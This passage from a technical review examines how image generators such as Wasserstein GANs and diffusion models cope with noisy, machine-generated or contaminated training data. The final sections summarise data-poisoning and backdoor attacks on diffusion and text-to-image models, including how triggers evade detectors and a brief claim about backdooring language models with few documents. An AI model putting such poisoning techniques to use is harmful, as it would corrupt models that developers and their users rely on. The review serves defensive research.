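The filter did badly on a table of 95,156 records with only about 30 outliers. The sliced filter had a detection score of 0.77 and the Sinkhorn filter 0.58, compared with 0.93 for Deep Isolation Forest. The researchers explain that so few outliers barely affect the distance, which then mostly reflects ordinary variation among the genuine records. Someone looking for a handful of planted images in a large collection would face the same problem.

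The sliced version also did poorly on molecules described by 300 numbers each. Even with 1,000 random lines, its average detection score was 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the Sinkhorn version scored 0.61. The sliced version did work on MNIST's 784-pixel images, probably because a white patch changes a digit so much that the change shows up along many lines.

Across 14 tables of ordinary data, the Sinkhorn and sliced filters averaged 0.76 and 0.77. Deep Isolation Forest averaged 0.79, and COPOD, a simple method that flags extreme values and needs no tuning, averaged 0.77. The transport filters are therefore useful for some shapes of data but not better detectors in general. The proof that they are optimal assumes that every outlier is either far enough away for the filter to remove it or close enough to do little harm.

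### Filters for real image collections

Developers of large image models mostly use simpler filters that check each image on its own. For *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a model trained directly on pixels, the developers first removed duplicates, then images that were unsafe, had low aesthetic scores, carried conspicuous watermarks or were of poor technical quality. They also saved each image as a JPEG and discarded it if the file was unusually small for its number of pixels, a sign of heavy compression or little detail. These filters can run on billions of images because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the collection.

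Such filters can help. DeVries and colleagues described every ImageNet picture by its Inception features, fitted a bell curve to each class and kept the most typical half. Their GAN's FID, measured against the full original collection, fell from 21.4 to 12.6. The FID also uses Inception features, which may explain part of the gain, but selecting with SwAV features still gave 16.7. Features from an untrained network gave 21.9, which was no improvement. This suggests that a filter's success depends more on how it represents the images than on its rule for choosing among them.

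Most of the removed images had nothing wrong with them. Among the red foxes, for example, the least typical pictures showed odd viewpoints or partly hidden animals. Recall fell from 0.62 to 0.59, which seems a small loss for the gain in FID, but recall is an average and so a poor guide to any particular rare group.

Briq, Wang and Kesselheim (2024), in *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models*, grouped ImageNet images into 1,000 clusters and kept those nearest the cluster centres. Training a diffusion model on 10% of the images gave an FID about 5 points better than training on all of them, though diversity fell noticeably once they removed more than 75%. On 28,000 celebrity faces, nearly every pruning method did worse than removing images at random.

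*RS-Prune* (2025) ranks satellite pictures by entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. Keeping the top 30% improved the FID from 61.69 to 32.86, but stricter filtering worsened it. Both studies gave every model the same limited amount of training, which favours small collections because the model sees each picture more often. The advantage might shrink with longer training.

Other recent results are less encouraging. In *ALADDIN* (2026), a system for swapping faces, filtering by aesthetic score and by how well pictures of the same person matched improved the FID by only 0.2. The largest test, in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), found that filtering did harm. Its researchers started with 1.18 billion web images and kept the 43% that passed simple limits on size, shape, brightness, saturation, entropy, watermarks and a score for naturalness. They trained the same text-to-image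 model on each version:

| | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet score over six feature networks (lower is better) | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Following prompts, GenEval (higher is better) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Rendering text (higher is better) | 0.524 | 0.118 |

The filtered model had the worse Fréchet score at all 32 checkpoints. However, each model had only one run, and the researchers warn that the Fréchet score may not fairly compare models trained on different data. The collapse in the filtered model's text rendering is stronger evidence that filtering did harm. Pictures of text on a plain background vary little in their pixels, so the entropy limit may have removed many of them.

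### Which genuine images disappear

A filter removes some kinds of image more often than others. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the aesthetic predictor used to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass a common quality threshold of 6.5, while those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to.

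They also scored pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. In the European paintings department, 483 of 2,289 scored at least 6, compared with 15 of 13,054 in Islamic art and none of 6,191 from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Part of this gap arises because the predictor gives flat pictures higher scores than objects. Only 12 of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects scored at least 6. But among modern paintings, which are all flat, 5,616 of 14,112 portraits scored at least 6 and none of 4,968 abstract works did.

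The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* avoids such losses by describing faults in captions instead of removing the pictures. Its training set still excludes duplicates and AI-generated images, but it keeps photographs with watermarks, blurred faces or compression damage, and their captions mention these faults. The model can then learn what a watermark looks like without adding one to every picture. This method requires a generator that takes text or labels as input, so an ordinary Wasserstein GAN would first need an extra input that marks an image as damaged.

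## What can be learned when most of the training images are degraded or machine-made?

A generator can learn to make clean images even if every training image is damaged, as long as the user knows roughly what the damage is like. The method is to damage the generated images in the same way before the critic compares them with the training set. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, this lowered a GAN's FID from 145.8 to 26.7, not far above the 18.8 of a GAN trained on clean images. Training on images made by other models is a different problem, and the main safeguard is a steady supply of real images.

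Removing or down-weighting images can work against a minority of outliers, but it does not help when every photograph is noisy, because the remaining images are noisy too. A Wasserstein GAN trained on them therefore learns the noisy distribution. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a 0–255 pixel scale moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by a distance of about 5.4 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is roughly a quarter of the distance between two photographs.

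That modest shift in pixels raises FID sharply. Kaneko and Harada (2019), in *Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained ordinary GANs on CIFAR-10 with this noise added to a quarter, half or all of the images. The GANs' FIDs against clean images were 30.5, 55.9 and 145.8 respectively.

### Damaging the generated images too

The remedy comes from Bora, Price and Dimakis (2018), in *AmbientGAN*. Let A be a random operation that imitates the damage, such as adding fresh noise or blacking out random pixels. With the Wasserstein loss, the objective is

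min over θ, max over 1-Lipschitz f: E[f(y)] − E[f(A(gθ(z)))]

where y is a damaged training image. The critic never scores a clean picture from either side. The generator's gradient passes back through A, so A has to be differentiable. After training, the user leaves A out and keeps the generator's clean output.

If the clean data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and the noise also has a variance of 1, the training data have a variance of 2, and an ordinary generator learns a variance of 2. An AmbientGAN adds the same noise to the generator's output before comparing it with the training data, so the two match only if the generator's own variance is 1. If the user wrongly assumes a noise variance of 0.5, the generator learns a variance of 1.5, and the mistake does not show up in the loss.

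The method can recover the clean distribution only if no other distribution produces the same damaged data. Bora and colleagues prove that this holds for several kinds of damage, including blur followed by noise, as long as neither completely removes any frequency. A Gaussian blur with Gaussian noise meets this condition. A blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour does not, because it turns alternating light and dark pixels into flat grey, however strong the contrast between them was.

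Another kind of damage is masking, which turns each pixel black with probability p. Suppose each picture has two pixels, each black or white, and p = ½. An all-white picture stays all white a quarter of the time, so if ⅛ of the damaged pictures are all white, ½ of the clean ones were. Another quarter of those all-white pictures lose only their right pixel, which produces ⅛ of the damaged pictures. If exactly ⅛ of the damaged pictures have only the left pixel white, then no clean picture looked like that. Working from the whitest pictures to the blackest recovers the share of each clean picture, even when individual damaged pictures cannot be repaired with certainty.

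The same argument works for any p below 1 and any number of pixels, but the proof requires impractically many images. The number grows with 1/(1 − p) to the power of twice the number of pixels. For MNIST digits with half the pixels blocked, that is more than 10⁴⁷⁰ images. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution over images, including ones far less regular than digits, so experiments are a better guide.

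In their AmbientGAN experiments, Bora and colleagues used the gradient-penalty Wasserstein GAN for some MNIST tests and a version with class labels for CIFAR-10. They compared AmbientGAN with repairing each image first and then training normally. On MNIST with blur and light noise, repairing the images and ignoring the damage both worked quite well. With heavier noise, both alternatives deteriorated quickly, while AmbientGAN kept a high Inception score. On CelebA, AmbientGAN produced recognisable faces after training on images with 95% of their pixels blocked.

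The researchers also reduced each MNIST digit to two one-dimensional projections by adding up the pixels along two random directions. When the model was given the directions, it reached an Inception score of 8.12, against 8.99 for a GAN trained on whole digits. Without them it reached 4.18, partly because some digits came out rotated or mirrored. On CelebA, the same approach produced only crude outlines of faces. In all these tests the researchers simulated exactly the damage they had applied, whereas most users know less about how their own images were damaged.

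### When the noise is unknown

Kaneko and Harada replace the known noise with a second generator that learns it. One network makes a picture, the other makes noise, and the discriminator compares their sum with the noisy training images. Without further restrictions the two networks could divide the work in any way, for instance with part of the picture ending up in the noise. So the researchers restrict the noise generator in one of two ways:

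- The first version assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel. The network only chooses how strong it is at each pixel.
- The second version randomly rotates the noise by quarter turns, shuffles its colour channels and inverts its colours. Most noise looks the same afterwards and a photograph doesn't, so the noise generator can't hold parts of a picture.

They tested the models on CIFAR-10 and reported the median FID of three runs. "Smeared" noise is blurred so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. The last column shows an ordinary GAN trained on images cleaned by Noise2Void, a denoiser that learns from noisy images alone.

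| Training images | Ordinary GAN | AmbientGAN, noise known | Gaussian version | Rotation version | Denoise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 18.8 | – | 19.5 | 18.7 | – |
| 25% noisy | 30.5 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| 50% noisy | 55.9 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
| All noisy | 145.8 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| All noisy, smeared | 165.3 | 30.3 | 163.4 | 32.2 | 163.8 |

The first row is the clean control that Nietert and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test lacked. The noise-robust models are no better than the ordinary GAN on clean images, so their large lead on noisy ones must come from handling the noise. Even when the noise is known exactly, the FID stays about 8 points above the clean score. Noise hides fine detail that a finite set of noisy images does not fully determine.

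In the last row, the Gaussian version does no better than the ordinary GAN because it assumes independent noise and so treats smeared noise as part of the picture. The rotation version still works, but it relies on the pictures changing when they are rotated or recoloured. It might therefore work less well on greyscale microscope images of cells, which look much the same any way up. In larger tests on photographs of bedrooms, some of the less restricted versions for brightness-dependent noise had trouble learning at all.

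These models use the ordinary GAN loss with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, so the figures don't apply directly to a Wasserstein GAN. The method should still apply, since it changes only the critic's input.

### Missing pixels in a diffusion model

A diffusion model, unlike a GAN, has no critic that can be given damaged images. It learns by adding noise to a training image and predicting the original from the result, so if the original is damaged, the model is trained to predict a damaged image. If some pixels are missing, one can compute the loss on only the visible pixels, but then the network isn't penalised for bad predictions at the missing ones.

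Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Ambient Diffusion*, solve this by erasing more pixels. They hide 10% of the visible pixels, give the network what is left, and compute the loss on all the pixels that were visible originally. The network can't tell from its input which gaps were there from the start, so it has to predict all of them well. If 80% of the pixels were missing originally, about one gap in 41 has a known value behind it. They prove that the best network then predicts the average clean image consistent with its input. The proof requires that every gap has some chance of hiding a known pixel. If the same corner were missing from every image, the method could not learn what belongs there.

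The method beat AmbientGAN on CIFAR-10 at every level of damage, though diffusion models are also much stronger generators than the GANs of 2018. Quality still fell steeply as more pixels were removed. The FID on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.85 with no pixels missing to 11.70 with 20% missing and 46.27 with 80%. The loss was smaller on faces, with an FID of 3.26 on complete CelebA-HQ images, 4.18 with 20% missing and 11.19 with 80%. Part of the loss comes from how the model generates images. The network is trained on inputs with missing pixels, so the researchers keep one mask throughout generation and let the model fill the masked pixels with their average value, which blurs them. The method also can't handle images that are both noisy and incomplete.

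### Using a bad image only where it is good enough

Later methods don't need to know how the images were damaged, but they do need some clean ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at every level, from nearly pure static to a faint grain. Adding noise to a sharp photograph and a blurred copy makes them harder to tell apart, until they are practically the same. Blurred photographs are therefore good training examples at high noise levels, where the model settles a picture's layout, but bad ones at low levels, where it settles the detail.

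Ambient Omni, a 2025 method, builds on this. It adds noise to each damaged image up to a threshold s, keeps only that noisy version, and uses it only for noise levels σ above s. Clean images serve at every level. Since the clean version of a damaged image is unavailable as a target, the loss compares the stored noisy image with

α × (the network's prediction) + (1 − α) × (the current, noisier image), where α = 1 − s²/σ²

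For s = 1.2 and σ = 2.4, α is 0.75. This works because the best guess at the stored image lies exactly a fraction α of the way from the current image to the best guess at the clean one. With enough data, a network that minimises this loss learns to predict the clean image without ever using it as a target. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the approach to discrete data.

*Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with Ambient Omni, uses it to remove part of the noise from the stored images, and trains again on the improved collection. The model's errors could build up if it cleaned the images completely, so the method stops early and treats the results as images with a lower level of noise. In the main CIFAR-10 test, one loop of this process reduced the noise level by a factor of 8.

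For that test they left 10% of the images intact and blurred or compressed the other 90%. The FIDs are:

| Damage to 90% of the images | Clean 10% only | All images, treated as clean | Ambient Omni | One loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur (0.6) | 8.79 | 11.26 | 5.69 | 4.95 |
| Medium blur (0.8) | 8.79 | 28.26 | 5.94 | 5.04 |
| Strong blur (1.0) | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.08 | 5.36 |
| JPEG, mild | 8.79 | 61.67 | 5.84 | 4.83 |
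| JPEG, medium | 8.79 | 91.55 | 6.19 | 5.53 |
| JPEG, strong | 8.79 | 112.43 | 6.26 | 5.46 |

Discarding the degraded nine tenths of the data gave better results than training on all of it as if it were clean, even when the blur was mild. Using the degraded images at high noise levels worked better than either, and the severity of the damage then made little difference. This is strong evidence that degraded images are worth keeping if one knows which they are. The scores are still well above, and so worse than, the roughly 2 that diffusion models reach on a fully clean CIFAR-10.

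The gain from the loop is smaller, between 0.7 and 1.0 points, but it exceeds the variation between repeated runs, which is less than 0.1. It also depends on the baseline. For mild blur, Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues list a baseline of 5.69 but mention that the original Ambient Omni work reported 5.34, which would cut the gain from 0.74 to 0.39. More loops helped up to a point, after which cleaning the images further made the model much worse. Each loop also requires restoring the whole damaged collection and training again, so the researchers recommend it only when data are scarcer than computing power.

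Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, report that slightly corrupting the match between training images and their labels or captions can improve the generated images. This does not contradict the table, because they left the pixels alone and did not test blurred or noisy photographs. The finding also has no counterpart in a Wasserstein GAN trained without labels.

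### Training on generated images

*Ambient Dataloops* carefully trains a model on its own output in a loop. The same approach helped with pictures made by other models. About 28% of the images in one text-to-image training set came from DiffusionDB, a collection of generated pictures of lower quality than the rest. Treating them as clean gave an FID of 12.37 on a standard set of captioned photographs. Using them only at high noise levels lowered the FID to 10.61, and one loop lowered it to 10.06.

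Without such care, the result depends on whether new real images are still added to the training data. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, tested the worst case, with no new real data, using a small Wasserstein GAN. They trained it on 100,000 points from five clusters in a plane, drew 5,000 points from it, trained a new model on those alone, and repeated this for ten rounds. The generated points drifted visibly away from the original clusters, and the Fréchet distance between the two grew.

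The drop from 100,000 points to 5,000 explains little of this drift by itself. A model estimating only the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 would typically be off by 0.014 after one round with 5,000 points and by about 0.045 after ten. Most of the drift probably comes from the network's own errors, which each new model learns as if they were data. A control trained on 5,000 fresh real points in each round would have shown whether the smaller sample was responsible.

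Zverev and colleagues also ran the experiment on images, training StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model on Flower102, a collection of flower photographs. Each later round used as many generated images as there had been real ones. The FID rose until the generated images were as far from the real flowers as CIFAR-10 images are, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated flowers fell almost to chance within a few rounds. Their conclusion that collapse is inevitable is too strong, because no real image entered training after the first round, and their theory concerns maximum likelihood, which a Wasserstein GAN doesn't use.

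In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026), real data keep arriving. Each round adds new real samples and new generated ones to everything collected so far, and the next model trains on the whole pile without knowing which are which. Let r be the share of real samples in each round, and suppose that a model trained on n real samples has an error of at most a constant times n to the power −p. The paper proves that after t rounds the error is at most of order

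t to the power −min(p, r)

with an extra factor of log t if p and r are equal. The model therefore converges to the real distribution however small the real share is, as long as it isn't zero.

The share r appears in the exponent because each new model's error includes the average error of all the earlier models, multiplied by 1 − r. If the error after s rounds is s to the power −b, its average over t rounds is about 1/(1 − b) times the latest error, so multiplying that average by 1 − r gives back the latest error exactly when b = r. Progress can therefore be very slow. If r is the limiting factor, halving the error takes four times as many rounds at r = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many at r = 0.1.

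For one-dimensional data and W1, p is ½, so generated samples don't slow convergence as long as more than half of the data added in each round is real. Wang and colleagues tested this with several models, including a Wasserstein GAN, on a mixture of two bell curves. In each of 2,000 rounds, they added 50 real points and, at r = 0.1, 450 generated ones. The measured rates broadly matched the theory. But the theorem assumes that training reaches its usual rate on any mixture of real and generated data. Nobody has shown this for Wasserstein GANs on images, and earlier measurements found that the critics in these models can be far from optimal.

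The image test trained a diffusion model on MNIST for 300 rounds, keeping its weights from one round to the next. Each round used 300 images, some real and the rest generated by the previous version of the model. The FID fell steadily whenever some of the images were real, and the model collapsed when none were. Because the total was fixed, a lower share of real images also meant fewer of them, so the test can't separate the harm done by generated images from the effect of having less real data.

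The theorem also covers biased real images. If they all come from the same distorted source, the models converge to the distorted distribution. A steady supply of photographs from one noisy camera would therefore stop the drift, but the generator would still learn the noise.

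## How much protection is possible against someone who chooses the alterations?

Theoretical guarantees for images are very weak, and nobody appears to have tested a robust Wasserstein GAN against a deliberate attack. Experiments on these models used random noise, stray digits and other outliers not chosen to get past the defence. Attacks on other image generators have worked with as little as 0.2% of the training images altered, although in that case the attacker also ran part of the training.

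### What makes recovery possible

Suppose an attacker may have replaced a share ε of a collection of pictures, and the collection contains a small group of odd ones. These may be genuine or planted, and the data look the same either way. A method can therefore succeed only if the correct result is nearly the same in both cases.

*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* expresses this as a condition called resilience. A distribution is resilient if deleting any share ε of it, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1, moves it by at most some small distance ρ in W1. A standard bell curve is quite resilient, since deleting its highest 5% moves it by 0.11. A distribution with 95% of its weight at 0 and 5% at 100 is not resilient, because deleting the 5% at 100 moves it by 5.

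To see why resilience is enough, suppose the clean distribution belongs to a known family whose members are all resilient at a share of 2ε. We pick any member that differs from the contaminated data in at most a share ε. The clean distribution also differs from the data in at most a share ε, so our pick and the clean distribution agree on at least 1 − 2ε of their weight. Deleting the rest from each leaves identical remainders. Each deletion moves its distribution by at most ρ, so our pick lies within 2ρ of the clean distribution.

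Without any restriction on the family, the error can be unlimited. A common restriction is bounded covariance, which means that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. In d dimensions, the best achievable W1 error is then of order

σ√(dε)

No method can beat this rate, because an attacker can make some pairs of distributions impossible to tell apart. Suppose the first distribution puts all its weight on one point, while the second keeps 1 − ε there and spreads the remaining ε around it in a bell curve with a variance of σ²/ε in each direction. The overall variance of the second in each direction is ε × σ²/ε = σ², so both belong to the family. An attacker can turn the second into the first by replacing a share ε of the data, so a training set that sits entirely on one point could have come from either. The spread-out part lies at a typical distance of σ√(d/ε) from the point, so the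 W1 distance between the two distributions is about ε × σ√(d/ε) = σ√(dε). Any estimate must be wrong by at least half that distance for one of the two.

The limit is proportional to the square root of ε, the fraction of bad images, so dividing that fraction by four only halves the error. For data with thin tails, like a bell curve's, the limit falls to about σε√d, which is 4.5 times smaller at ε = 5%.

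### The limit in numbers for CIFAR-10

Two CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart, so a photograph is typically about 14 from the mean image. At ε = 5%, a version of the theorem that uses only this typical distance gives a limit of 14 × √0.05 ≈ 3.1, multiplied by an unknown constant.

Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two images can be more than 55 apart, so replacing 5% of them can change W1 by at most 2.8. A plain Wasserstein GAN that copied the contaminated data perfectly would also satisfy that bound. The theoretical guarantee is therefore no better here than the bound that follows from the pixel range. It is more useful for data in which an outlier can lie arbitrarily far away.

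### Half the data, or a third

An estimator's breakdown point is the share of planted data at which an attacker can make its answer worthless. The breakdown point for recovering a distribution is one half, because beyond that the planted data could outnumber the clean data.

The limit is lower when partial transport, which may leave a share ε unmatched, is used to estimate the distance between two contaminated collections. Nietert and colleagues prove that the estimate breaks down when ε reaches one third. Suppose the clean distributions are P and Q, and an attacker replaces a third of the first collection with images from Q and a third of the second with images from P. The collections then follow ⅔P + ⅓Q and ⅓P + ⅔Q, which differ in at most a third of their weight. A plan that may leave a third unmatched therefore gives a distance of 0, however far apart P and Q are. When ε is below one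 third, the possible error includes 3ε times the true distance, or 15% of it when ε is 5%. This matters more for someone comparing two image collections than for a GAN, because the generated images aren't contaminated.

### The error from having too few images

The limits for recovering a distribution assume unlimited data. With n images, the guarantee gains another error term, proportional to n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions,

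50,000^(−1/3,072) ≈ 0.996

The term equals 1 for a single image, and 50,000 images reduce it by less than half a percent. Halving it would take 2^3,072 images, so the bound provides no guarantee with 50,000 images.

Photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Nietert and colleagues show that the rate improves if the data have a lower effective dimension. With 20 effective dimensions the term would be 0.58, and with 10 it would be 0.34. They say the bound becomes uninformative at a dimension of roughly log n, which is about 11 here, and photographs would have to be very simple to fall below that.

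The same problem arises with clean data, so it isn't specific to the robust methods. Nietert and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator avoids this error in the worst case without further assumptions about the data. They also cite work suggesting that, with networks of practical size, a generator can solve its game against the critic exactly and still be far from the data in W1.

*Wasserstein Filtering*, the filter that removes suspect images before training, reaches the same σ√(dε) rate under narrower assumptions about the attack. Its proof of optimality requires the number of dimensions to be at most of order 1/ε, which is about 20 for 5% outliers. The digit images in the paper's experiment have 784 dimensions, although the paper calls its conditions "highly practical".

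In 2024, some of the same researchers published a fast method that reaches the limit for data with bounded covariance, but it does not carry over to Wasserstein GANs. *Wasserstein Filtering* also criticizes the method for assuming that data vary equally in every direction, which photographs do not.

### Why the good results remain unexplained

Suppose we ignore sampling error and training brings the robust objective within δ of its minimum, which adds only an error of order δ. The guarantee still requires every distribution the generator can produce to be resilient, and the experiments did not enforce this.

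Nietert and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible generator can minimise the objective whether or not it reproduces the outliers. If 5% of the training data are outliers and ε is set to 5%, the loss can be 0 when outliers make up anywhere from 0 to 5.3% of the output. The objective alone therefore can't explain why their model did so much better than the control on CIFAR-10.

They suggest that the training procedure has an implicit bias, meaning it tends to reach some minimisers rather than others. This may be because the extra term keeps the critic flat over the highest-scoring images, so a generator that learns the photographs first is not then pushed to learn the noise.

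The evidence suggests that the generator is flexible enough to violate the theory's restriction when nothing enforces it. Unmodified Wasserstein GANs of the same kind learned to produce digits and noise alongside photographs.

If the order of learning is what matters, the protection should fail when the generator comes to the outliers before the genuine images.

### Outliers that are cheap to move

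Robust transport methods treat an image as an outlier if it has to be moved far. Fatras (2022), in *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers*, studied the case where some wrong images have to be moved a shorter distance than the right ones.

Suppose all generated images are at 0, 95% of the data are clean and at 10, and 5% are outliers at 1. Dropping the outliers reduces the total transport (mass times distance) by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, whereas dropping the same amount of clean data reduces it by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A transport plan that may drop 5% of the data therefore drops only clean data. The outliers' share of what remains rises to 5.3%, so the robust method does slightly worse than doing nothing.

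Fatras found the same in practice. In a test with 1,000 points in a plane, 10% of one set were outliers lying close to the other set. Partial transport did worse than ordinary transport because it moved the outliers and left some clean points unmoved. Another test started from 3,000 pictures of random noise and changed their pixels step by step to match a collection of 2,700 faces and 300 noise pictures. Ordinary and partial transport both ended with noise among the faces.

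The proposed remedy is a classifier that learns to tell the training images from the generated ones. If it classifies a training image as generated, the method treats the image as an outlier and sets its weight to 0. An ordinary classifier memorises which set each image came from, outliers included. Fatras prevents this by penalising the classifier when its output changes after a tiny change to the image. The classifier found all the noise pictures among the faces with this penalty and none without it.

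A further version raises the cost of moving a suspect image instead of removing it, but it doesn't fit the objective of a Wasserstein GAN. The GAN experiment therefore used the removal version, combined with the partial transport loss at a setting of 0.1. The outliers in CIFAR-10 were pictures resembling the generator's own output. The Inception scores, where higher is better, were:

| Share of outliers | Gradient penalty only | Partial transport, 0.1 | Partial transport, 0.25 | Classifier and partial transport, 0.1 |
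|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.98 | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.80 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 3.92 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| 15% | 2.89 | 2.61 | 3.36 | 4.99 |

Partial transport without the classifier beat the plain Wasserstein GAN in some rows and lost in others, whereas it clearly led in the test by Nietert and colleagues. Adding the classifier gave the best score in every row. The scores don't fall as outliers increase, which would be expected if the classifier removed all of them. But there is no run on clean data, so part of the gain could be a general improvement unrelated to outliers.

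The remedy works poorly when the generator is good, because the generator's pictures look like the training set and a classifier can't separate two sets that overlap. Fatras warns that the outliers may then gain influence, because the method discards clean images by mistake. The method also catches only wrong images that resemble the generator's output, so an attacker who makes the wrong images resemble the genuine photographs would get past it.

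### Hidden triggers in diffusion models

Most research on deliberate attacks concerns diffusion models. A backdoor is a change that leaves a model behaving normally until its input contains a hidden pattern, called a trigger, and then makes it output a picture of the attacker's choice. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, compared a new attack with two earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attempts in which the trigger produced the chosen picture:

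| Share of images altered | TooBad | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 98% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 96% | 74% |

Altering 0.2% of CIFAR-10 means altering 100 pictures. Models of an older, score-based type were much harder to attack. The new attack had to alter 25% of the images to reach a success rate of 69%, and earlier attacks did not work at all below 50%.

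Other studies altered larger shares of the training images. *Parasite* (2025) reports a high attack success rate at 5%, with almost no effect on FID, and image quality collapsed only at about 45%. In *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark, two earlier attacks did poorly on high-resolution faces even at 50%, perhaps because training was too short. Truong and Le reached 98% success on faces at 5%, but with a model that works on compressed images, so the results aren't directly comparable.

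Truong and Le tested three detectors, which examine a finished model and try to reconstruct its trigger. None of them detected any model altered by the new attack. The detectors do work on conspicuous triggers. PureDiffusion, the best of them, detected every model with VillanDiffusion's visible trigger, and every model from the new attack once the researchers removed the limit that keeps its trigger faint. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) evaluates PureDiffusion with 10% to 50% of the training data altered, far more than the 0.2% in the new attack.

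The attacker in *TooBad* supplies the altered pictures, runs the fine-tuning, and then publishes the model for others to download. A robust training objective is no defence against this, because the attacker decides how to train.

### Attacks through the training images alone

An attacker who controls only the data has a harder job than one who also controls the training, at least with GANs. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) tested adding chosen pictures to a GAN's training set and found it difficult to get a model that both produced those pictures and otherwise behaved normally. The attacks that worked better also changed the training procedure.

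Backdoor attacks on text-to-image models can work without any control over training. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes attacks that add pictures with mismatched captions to the fine-tuning data, and an indirect one that corrupts the model writing the captions. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) therefore overgeneralize in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* when they state that every existing backdoor attack on generative models needs some control over training.

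Mohus and colleagues propose an attack that needs only the data. It changes how often two features occur together but leaves the frequency of each feature unchanged. Suppose two unrelated features each appear in half of the pictures. If the attacker alters 10% of the pictures, all showing just one of the two features, so that half of them show both and half show neither, the features acquire a correlation of 0.2. A generator trained on the altered pictures learns a connection that doesn't exist, which could mislead anyone who uses its output as data.

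They tested this on a GAN (Diffusion StyleGAN) and a diffusion model, using CelebA faces and a collection of food pictures. In both models the association between the features shifted significantly, while the FID stayed comparable. They conclude that no existing defence is equipped for the attack, and they call checking every pair of features infeasible. I would put that last claim less strongly for labelled features, because CelebA's 40 labels make only 780 pairs.

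Someone who knows the correct frequencies can easily run a check of that size. It is harder to protect against an attacker who picks a feature that nobody has labelled.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) describes tools that let owners protect their images by making invisible changes so that models fail to learn from them. *Nightshade* (2023) goes further and describes an attack meant to corrupt what a text-to-image model learns about one subject, such as dogs, through altered pictures that developers collect from the web. The attack requires no access to the training process.

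LightShed, a later defence, trains a network to reconstruct the hidden change in a picture and then subtracts it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed works well on several kinds of alteration, including ones like Nightshade's, and attributes this to their regular structure. But a defence that learns from known alterations may not recognise a new one. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that LightShed failed to remove the changes made by Mist, another protection tool. Participants judged the clean originals better than LightShed's output more than 85% of the time.

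*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of this collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for about $60. The survey also reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, so the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. Whether this holds for image generators is unclear.

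### What this means for robust Wasserstein GANs

None of these attack studies includes a robust Wasserstein GAN, and the tests of the weight network, the median of means and partial transport include no deliberate attack. There are two reasons to expect little protection. A backdoored model can match the clean distribution exactly whenever the trigger is absent, so a small W1 error doesn't rule out a backdoor. The false association between two features also changes W1 very little, because altering 10% of the pictures changes W1 by at most a tenth of the average change to an altered picture.

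Partial transport might even help the attacker. If the critic gives the altered pictures ordinary scores, the limited share of pictures that the loss can leave out will be unusual but genuine ones. A simple first test would be to train the partial transport model and its control on the altered faces from Mohus and colleagues, and measure how strongly the two features are correlated in each model's output.
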